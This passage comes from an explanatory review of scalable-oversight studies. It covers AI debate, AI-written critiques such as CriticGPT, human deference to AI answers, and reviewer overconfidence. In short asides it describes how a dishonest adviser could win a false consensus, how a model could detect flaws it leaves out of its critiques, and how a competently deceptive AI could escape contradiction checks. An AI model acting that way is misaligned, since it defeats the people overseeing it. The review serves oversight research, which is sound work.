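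Jiang and colleagues took expert-level questions from GPQA and two other collections and kept only 620 questions on which one adviser started out right and the other wrong. Averaged across the tests, judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after the collaborative exchange. When the two advisers gave independent advice instead, judges scored 57.0%.

The debate figure is especially poor because a judge who chose between the advisers' two answers at random would have been right half the time. Accuracy varied widely around the average, with one judge reaching 69.2% after debates on GPQA questions but only 32.6% after debates on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Still, debate gave the judges no reliable way to tell which adviser was right on specialist questions that they could read in full but seldom answer.

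The collaborative exchange did better than debate with weaker judges, largely because they no longer had to check the answers themselves. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge that Jiang and colleagues examined in detail accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Success therefore depended almost entirely on the advisers. Following the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the whole procedure, but a supervisor would first have to know which adviser was better. The advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

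Sometimes the advisers agreed on the wrong answer. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges advised by GPT-4o were right 38.6% of the time when the advisers worked together and 58.0% when they advised independently. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 37.5% and 56.8%. Separate opinions at least show the judge that the answer is open to dispute, which a false consensus hides. Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are honest. A dishonest adviser would only have to persuade the other, and the judge would almost certainly accept the answer they agreed on.

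## Do AI-written critiques help people find errors in code and text?

In the debates with AI judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first objection. It may therefore be enough to give people an AI's work with a list of objections, without a debate. OpenAI tried this with human reviewers, first on summaries and then on code.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to imitate how people summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and how they point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

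Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model and could adopt one with a click. The labellers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

Some of those extra flaws might not have been real. To check, the researchers had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and later judge whether other labellers had found it. Those labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged that 73% of all flaws reported without critiques were valid, and 71% of those reported with critiques. The number of valid flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, so the number of invalid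 ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

This was a real improvement, but the labellers already had the skill for the job. Any careful reader could follow the texts, and evaluating a summary took about ten minutes, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The labellers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critiques could point them to passages they had skipped. The model had also learned to criticise from the same pool of labellers. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help people notice flaws they could have found themselves, which is less help than the bakery owner needed.

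OpenAI hoped to go much further, with assistants that would take on "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation" and leave people to say what they prefer. One obstacle was that the model could detect flaws it did not describe. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having the model write two summaries and comparing two methods of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging whether the described flaws were real and how serious they were. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, and the gap was no smaller in larger models.

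A supervisor who learns only that an answer is probably flawed has no specific error to check. If an AI could detect the problem with clause 22 but not describe it, the bakery owner would have to take its warning on trust. However, the gap does not prove that the model had located flaws and left them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that its estimates might have reflected a writing style that was more common in weaker summaries. On simple addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimates.

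### Training a critic on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. They called this critic CriticGPT.

The training began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. For each bug, they wrote the comment a good reviewer would have left. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement.

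Next, the contractor compared three AI critiques of the altered program with the comment describing the planted bug. The contractor recorded whether each critique reported that bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, and also gave it an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

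Planting bugs made critiques easier to rate. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they might not be able to tell whether an obscure objection was true. They agreed more when they could compare the critiques with a description of a known bug. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

Planting bugs provides ground truth with less effort than finding bugs that somebody else has hidden. But CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. To train a critic of dosing protocols in the same way, developers would need people who knew enough pharmacology to plant convincing mistakes, including those a formula produces for frail patients.

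When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure made it quote passages and comment on each one. The procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages,

where m is a number the researchers could adjust. A larger m favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training an AI.

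One of CriticGPT's critiques shows how hard it can be to tell valid objections from exaggerated ones. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the folder /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. It was right, because a location in /safedir2 begins the same way. In the same critique, it warned that opening files only for reading could "create unintended vulnerabilities". This was greatly exaggerated, since permission to read a file is safer than permission to change it. A person who had never programmed could understand the first objection once somebody wrote out the two folder names, but might find the second just as alarming.

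### Who the reviewers were

On programs with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more bugs than contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Those errors came from ChatGPT answers in which a person had already noticed a clear problem, so the test left out errors that people had overlooked.

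In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some and less often added their own. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working without help. OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that raters preferred the team's critique to one written without help in 60% of comparisons. The figure would have been 50% if there were no difference between the two.

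The contractors were programmers who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they spent about fifty minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, which let them test an objection before accepting it. The non-programmers in New York University's pilots had only a search engine, which they hardly used.

Even so, the contractors sometimes lacked relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. McAleese and colleagues ranked this as the second most important reason CriticGPT did better, after the contractors' shorter reviews and ahead of the difficulty of the bugs. This suggests that a critic can fill some gaps in a skilled reviewer's knowledge. The researchers did not report how well contractors judged comments about unfamiliar libraries.

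CriticGPT also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, the researchers showed its critique to a reviewer, who agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second person rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. Selection may explain some of the difference, if the second group also contained answers in which CriticGPT would have found no problems.

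However, critiques made no significant difference in the study's most direct test of whether people reached the right verdict. Skilled contractors from the same pool saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed. They had twenty minutes to pick the right one and could not run any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

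### What a false alarm costs

In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 16 of the faulty programs and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so 40% of its flags are correct. Whether the flags help depends on the person reading them.

| Reader | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the critic and approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
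| Accepts every flag | 16 | 24 | 72 |
| Dismisses three flags in four at random | 4 | 6 | 78 |
| Dismisses 18 of the 24 false alarms and no others | 16 | 6 | 90 |

A reader who accepts every flag judges fewer programs correctly than someone who approves them all without looking. Accepting every flag may still be the better policy. It prevents 16 faults but causes 24 unnecessary rejections, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely would in aviation software. But a script that rejected every flagged program would do as well as this reader.

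Scepticism alone doesn't help either. A reader who dismisses flags at random lets 16 faulty programs through, and still 40% of the remaining flags are correct. The last reader does better because she can tell real bugs from invented ones. Of the 22 programs she rejects, 16 (73%) are faulty.

The best setting for the critic also depends on the reader's skill, because a more thorough critic is more useful to a reader who can check it. Suppose a setting that produces longer critiques flags 19 of the faulty programs and 48 of the sound ones. The reader who accepts everything catches three more faults and wrongly rejects 24 more programs. If the skilled reader still dismisses three quarters of the false alarms, she catches the same three faults but wrongly rejects only six more programs.

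False alarms do further damage when developers train an AI on the verdicts. If most of the 24 invented flags were about a short program lacking code to handle unlikely errors, the reader who accepted them all would teach the AI to add such code everywhere. McAleese and colleagues say more generally that critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. They did not train an AI on critic-assisted ratings to see whether its code improved.

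At the original setting, the critic fails to flag four faulty programs, and reviewers who only judge its flags will miss them, however skilled they are. Someone has to examine the programs independently, as CriticGPT's contractors occasionally did when they added their own comments.

### Whether critics find the flaws that experts find

A critic may also flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The FindTheFlaws tests check the errors that AI models name against experts' notes. The best model did better than one clinician on medical questions and about as well as three clinicians on surgery. The table gives Recchia and colleagues' results for other subjects.

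| Flawed material | Best model named the error | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 69.1% | 78.5%, a model shown the correct solution |
| Solutions applying mathematical and scientific theorems | 87.4% | 90.5%, a model shown the correct solution |
| Sentences about US contract and evidence law | 81.9% | 58.7%, human experts |
| Sentences about the invented language Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7%, a human expert |
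| Arguments about whether a Python program is correct | 76.8% | 59.6%, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a Python program but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4%, human experts |

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. In most of these subjects, the best models already named the error the expert had identified more than half the time. In science, a model did noticeably better when it could compare the flawed solution with a correct one. This suggests that models of that generation missed errors they could have described if they had known the right answer.

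Judging the Python arguments is the task most like reviewing a critic's flags, since an argument against a correct program is a false alarm. Human experts achieved an F1 score of 0.89 when judging whether each argument reached the right verdict on the program, while the best model achieved 0.97. An AI might therefore be able to dismiss many false alarms itself, at least on short programs like these, but someone would still have to verify that its dismissals were reliable.

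Models and experts both did badly on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. This matters for the 16 correct flags in the worked example. If a critique attributes a faulty program's failure to empty input when the cause is negative numbers, the reader will rightly reject the program, but the programmer may fix the wrong thing. The test itself may partly explain the poor results, since Recchia and colleagues think some of these arguments may have no single agreed fault.

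The percentages depend on another AI model's judgment of whether each description matched the expert's. They also cover only flawed material, so a critic could score well and still invent errors in correct work.

### AI reviewers at work

Software companies have since made AI critics part of everyday work. A programmer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and colleagues review it before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process among 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

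By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at about half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with human comments still rose by roughly two thirds, but the number merged or closed without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

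This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix from the same developer than by a new feature. He et al. treat these as coarse measures, which can miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also labelled its own AI-written code and may have used AI for safer changes. The results are consistent with AI critics catching most of the errors people used to catch, but also with errors that nobody had noticed by April 2026.

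Developers are mostly positive about AI code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others last summer. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code. Asked about its effect on their reviews, 78% reported better quality, 4% reported worse quality, and 68% said they had become faster. These are developers' own impressions, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

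Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads had led them to try it. AI reviews also create some work. Among developers who had responded to AI comments, 89% had checked whether a comment was valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Like the last reader in the table, these developers sort real problems from false alarms, and they are professionals who often know the code.

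Most developers (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as whether a change is well designed and solves the right problem. Some interviewees could leave small defects to AI. But 40% of respondents said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, compared with 26% who saw it less often. According to interviewees, such code may pass all its tests and fix the immediate problem, and it takes domain expertise to see what else it will affect. One recalled an AI-written fix that worked but introduced a fault in the way almost everyone views their email. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code.

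Reviewers used to check a colleague's work less closely if that colleague usually wrote code that worked. Now they often can't tell how much of a pull request its author has read, and one interviewee said that every change needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

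## Do assisted non-experts judge the answer or defer to it?

Non-experts can close much of the gap to experts by copying an AI's answers, without overseeing it at all. If they answer the questions they know and copy the AI on the rest, they can outscore both the AI and their own unaided work without checking any of the AI's answers.

### How copying can pass for oversight

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60. She gets 15 of those guesses right, so she scores 55 alone. An AI gets 70 right, including 28 of the 40 she knows and 42 of the 60 she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the AI on the 60, she scores 82. That is 12 points more than the AI, but she has accepted all 18 of its wrong answers on the 60.

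Her 12 corrections are real, but they come from things she already knew and the AI didn't, so a better AI would make them unnecessary. Suppose the next model gets all 40 of her questions right, along with 48 of the other 60.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person answers what she knows and copies the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI | 55 | 70 | 82 |
| Next AI | 55 | 88 | 88 |

If she knows a share k of the answers and the AI is right on a share s of those, her advantage over the AI is

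k × (1 − s).

Her contribution is zero once the AI knows everything she knows (s = 1), however many mistakes it still makes elsewhere. The second AI makes 12 mistakes, and she accepts them all. If experts score 90, the share of the gap closed rises from 77% with the first AI to 94% with the second, even though she no longer contributes anything.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic turned Cotra's sandwiching proposal into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). One group of participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection covering school to professional subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it. Participants could chat with an AI assistant however they liked, and afterwards answered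 a separate set of questions alone.

Each group had five members, but the results cover only four in each. Bowman and colleagues left out the one person in each group who scored far higher alone than the others (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who lack something the AI can supply.

| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
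| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By these figures, the help closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. This seemed like a success for oversight, since people with an unreliable assistant had outscored it by about ten points. Participants also described what sounded like cross-examination. They said they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, put each option to the AI as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat itself.

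Bowman and colleagues interpreted the result more cautiously, as a sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models. They did not think it justified using the method on more capable ones. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for an unsolved problem. They sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little to check them. On the exam questions, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy.

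A rough calculation shows how much of people's scores with the AI copying could explain. If people either knew an exam answer or guessed blindly among four options, their unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying the AI's direct answers on the rest would have raised their score to 75.6%, almost exactly what they scored with its help. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't, and only four people took part. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points less than people achieved.

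### What the transcripts showed

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, and accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the AI at all. Participants were also right less often when they reset the conversation, although resetting was supposed to expose the AI's mistakes. The pattern was stronger in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a better model.

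We would expect this pattern if people answer what they know and otherwise defer, since they would need no conversation when they know the answer and only a short one when they defer. But hard questions would produce the same pattern, because people spend longer on them and still get more of them wrong. The reanalysis can't separate the two explanations, and Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference may account for some of the gain.

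On the stories, participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong. They had no prior knowledge of the stories, so the strategy was of little use there. They could instead ask the AI for a quotation and search the text for it, which takes no training. Participants therefore more plausibly checked the AI's work on the stories than on the exams, where checking would have required knowledge of the subject.

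The result was less favourable on exam questions with a stronger AI. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and had 650 online workers chat with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o when it received the full question directly. Some of this gap arose because people left out details the AI needed when they asked their questions. They could sometimes spot errors in the AI's reasoning, but they had more opportunities to do so with Llama, which made more errors. In pilots, most people found the college questions too hard and tended to accept the AI's first answer.

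### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer from their own knowledge. The AIs were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are little evidence of how accurate current models are, but they may still be evidence of how people treat an AI that is usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, got three of each person's four right. People scored 55% before any help and 69% after chatting with the AI, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its direct answers. A second group first read AI-written arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate, and scored 73%, not significantly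 different from the AI's score.

People who had read the arguments did better than the other group on the questions the AI got wrong, so the arguments seem to have helped where help mattered most. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

Across both groups, people chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the AI itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. So people did something like real checking on about one in five of the AI's mistakes. But they failed to choose the right answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the AI's direct answer was right, which more than cancelled their corrections. Catching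 contradictions would not work against an AI that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects, for $17.50 a question. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the first two suggestions were to find the exact meanings of the two candidate verbs.

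People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. So people who spent twenty minutes researching each question did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. Ten other people who used web search and never saw the AI's answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer makes good researchers less accurate, but some laypeople could evidently find much of what they needed.

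### Why research made people surer

The main finding is that people became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use, but it generally did not help them find the AI's mistakes.

Many participants explained that they took the absence of a direct contradiction as support for the AI. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

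Some increase in confidence would be reasonable even without any bias. Suppose a person is 75% sure of the AI's answer before researching it, and her research never casts doubt on a right answer. If her research would expose four in five wrong answers, finding nothing should make her 94% sure. If it would expose only one in five, finding nothing should make her 79% sure. A lawyer who looks for a flaw in a legal argument and finds none has therefore learned much more than a layperson who does the same. The layperson errs by treating the two searches as equally informative, but judging how informative a search is takes some knowledge of the field.

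The AI's suggestions did not make up for this. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. In the first wave, participants with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without them. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, which offered $15 for each right answer and did not require people to use the full 20 minutes.

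Recchia and colleagues say plainly that this settles little. They tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions and did not test multi-round debate. They think the bias might be weaker with a stronger method, or where the answers are easier to evaluate, for example because the judges are experts.

### Corrections lost and gained

A newer experiment covers more topics and suggests that people defer even when the AI does not tell them which answer it prefers. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including factual claims, agents' plans that might be unsafe, and conversations in which an AI might be deceptive. Three raters voted on each item. One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale.

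| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters without help | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Raters with candidate answers | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On some datasets, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one less than a fifth of the time. With a second form of help, in which Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in many of them, accuracy rose to 64.5%, but raters corrected only 21.8% of Gemini's mistakes, down from 36.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes, but the results resemble what Jain and colleagues found when fact-checkers saw the AI's verdicts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*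 (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a rater always defers to a persuasive explanation. Such deference could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and r the share of its right answers that people get wrong. Compared with copying the AI, people gain

(1 − a) × c − a × r.

People do better than copying the AI's answers only if c / r is greater than a / (1 − a), where c is the chance that they correct a wrong answer, r is the chance that they change a right answer to a wrong one, and a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 75% of the time, c must be more than three times r. At 90% it must be more than nine times r, and at 96%, more than 24 times. In Recchia's first experiment the ratio was about two. Shi's raters needed a ratio above 1.9 to beat Sonnet, but theirs was about 1.5 without help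 and 1.2 with candidate answers.

### What a method has to beat

An oversight method should at least beat simply accepting the AI's answer. Many debate experiments set an easier standard. They assigned the AI consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing methods with "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it actually favours. They knew of no published test in which a method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

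A stricter comparison would also account for what people already know. Researchers could record each person's answer and confidence before showing any AI output, then calculate the score that person would get by keeping their confident answers and copying the AI on the rest. In the invented example that score is 82, so a method that raised the person's score from 55 to 80 would have beaten the AI but done no better than she could have by copying it when unsure.

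As AI improves, people must also become more selective in rejecting its answers to keep doing better than they would by copying them. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, people gave up false answers about three times as readily as true ones. Those were people's own first answers, but if the same ratio held for an AI's answers, debate would beat copying only while the AI was right less than about 77% of the time. A supervisor might accept a lower ratio where missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

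Better models will also answer harder questions, and an experiment that holds difficulty constant cannot show whether a method still works as questions get harder. Engels and colleagues studied debates in which the questions stayed the same. Recchia and colleagues point out that the more capable judges in those debates may have done better just because they knew more of the answers. They suggest testing whether extra time helps or hurts judges who start out believing the wrong answer.

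They also suggest showing judges the AI's answer before the oversight method begins. A supervisor will often know or be able to guess what the AI concluded. Someone judging whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals may already be inclined to believe it, because it is usually right about other things and her employer would like the answer to be yes.

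## Do reviewers of AI-written code and analysis know what they have missed?

A reviewer who doesn't realise that a piece of work is beyond her will probably approve it instead of asking an expert to look at it. The bakery owner never called a lawyer, because the short analysis of her contract seemed clear to her. Recent studies of programming and data analysis have examined how well reviewers' confidence predicts their mistakes.

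### Measuring overconfidence

Overconfidence is the difference between how sure people are and how often they are right:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy.

A reviewer who is 85% sure of her verdicts on average and gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 15 points.

The average can be misleading. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each review the same 100 programs and judge 76 of them correctly. When they are less than 70% sure of a verdict, they pass the program to an expert, who is always right.

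| | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Programs passed on | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 90% on 60 programs, 55% on 40 | 0 points | 40 | 6 |
| Ben | 76% on all | 0 points | 0 | 24 |
| Cleo | 90% on all | 14 points | 0 | 24 |

Ana is right on 54 of the 60 programs she feels sure about and on 22 of the other 40, so the expert corrects 18 of her 24 errors. Cleo never asks for help. If she learned to say 76% instead of 90%, she would no longer be overconfident, but like Ben, she still wouldn't ask. Reviewers need to be less sure about the cases they get wrong, which an average doesn't measure.

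The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and Ana scores 0.153, Ben 0.182 and Cleo 0.202. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists the Brier score among the usual measures for AI models' confidence. Studies of human reviewers often use rating scales instead of percentages, which makes both the score and the simple difference hard to calculate.

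Overconfidence also depends on how much of the work is faulty. A reviewer who approves every program with 90% confidence is not overconfident on average if nine in ten are sound, but on the faulty ones her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 90 points.

### An early warning from security

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

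One task was to write the function from the CriticGPT example, which should open files only inside the /safedir folder. The assistant often made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Of the people with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure function, compared with 29% of those without it. Those who succeeded either already knew the proper method or found it online, and people with an assistant may have searched less.

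The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, yet rated their answers as more secure on average on all five. Among people with the assistant, those whose solutions were insecure trusted it more than those whose solutions were secure. On the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

The comparison group was very small, so 29% means four people. Across all tasks, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Codex was also far weaker than current assistants, so its rate of insecure code is mainly of historical interest.

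### Business users reading data analyses

Perry's participants could read code, but for *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. An AI model wrote and ran code to answer eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at an invented television company. The participants read plain-language descriptions of the model's methods and results. The researchers had edited these descriptions to match the code, but they did not plant any flaws, because the model's analyses already contained some.

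A highlighted note on every task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes. They had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before looking for problems, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, they found no flaw consistently, and some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions were missed by all ten participants. When asked to estimate the effect of choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. When asked to find a way to increase sales, it kept advertising and other factors within their past ranges. Nobody questioned this, although spending more than ever before is an obvious option that requires no knowledge of statistics. Most participants also didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which a marketing professional would normally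 consider.

Virk and Liu categorized the flaws participants found according to the knowledge involved, and a flaw could belong to more than one category. They report 79 flaws and say that 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% required neither kind of knowledge. (The percentages can't all be shares of 79 but fit a total of 54, which may be the number of distinct flaws.) These figures describe the flaws participants found, not the proportion of each type they caught, so technical flaws may make up most of the total because the AI's analyses contained more of them.

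Participants noticed mistakes on the page more often than things the AI had left out. For instance, none of them named a missing factor that the AI should have added to help predict sales. This supports the standards argument. It also complicates the case for domain expertise, because the participants knew marketing but often failed to apply that knowledge to marketing problems within a statistical analysis.

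Virk and Liu did not ask for confidence ratings, so we can't calculate overconfidence. In several cases, though, participants found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied. A warning that covers all eight analyses may make reviewers more cautious, but it doesn't identify which step to doubt.

### Programmers judging assertions

Some researchers propose reducing the amount of code programmers have to review by having an AI write assertions for them to check. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, for example if a function's result is not in alphabetical order.

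*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell when an AI-written assertion is wrong. In the study, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short functions. The assertions were a balance of correct and incorrect ones, and the programmers could assume that the functions were correct.

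The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was about the same whether their verdicts were right or wrong.

This scale doesn't measure probability, so we can't calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from the ratings. If a rating of 4 meant 80%, overconfidence would be about 6 points on correct assertions and 31 on incorrect ones, but some programmers may only have meant "fairly sure". However we read the scale, the programmers' confidence did not differ between right and wrong verdicts, so, like Ben and Cleo, they could not have used it to decide when to call an expert.

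One function returns the elements common to two lists, listing each once. The incorrect assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion checks for [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of programmers recognised this assertion as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function. For another function, they leaned towards rejection instead, with 82% recognising the incorrect assertion and only 18% the correct one.

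A rough calculation suggests that such a review might add little. Suppose 90% of an AI's assertions are correct and programmers judge them as accurately as they did in the experiment. Then 93% of the assertions they accept would be correct, compared with 90% without review, and more than four in five of those they reject would also be correct. Real reviewers might behave differently if they knew that errors were rare.

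Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The programmers often looked for an input that would break an assertion, but mostly after they had begun to suspect it, so an incorrect assertion that aroused no suspicion might never get that test. In 12 of the 50 responses, programmers relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong, and 7 of those 12 verdicts were incorrect, compared with 4 of the other 38. Relying on such a feeling might be a better reason to ask for help than low stated confidence, although harder assertions could have led programmers both to rely on feeling and to make errors.

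### What students and researchers report

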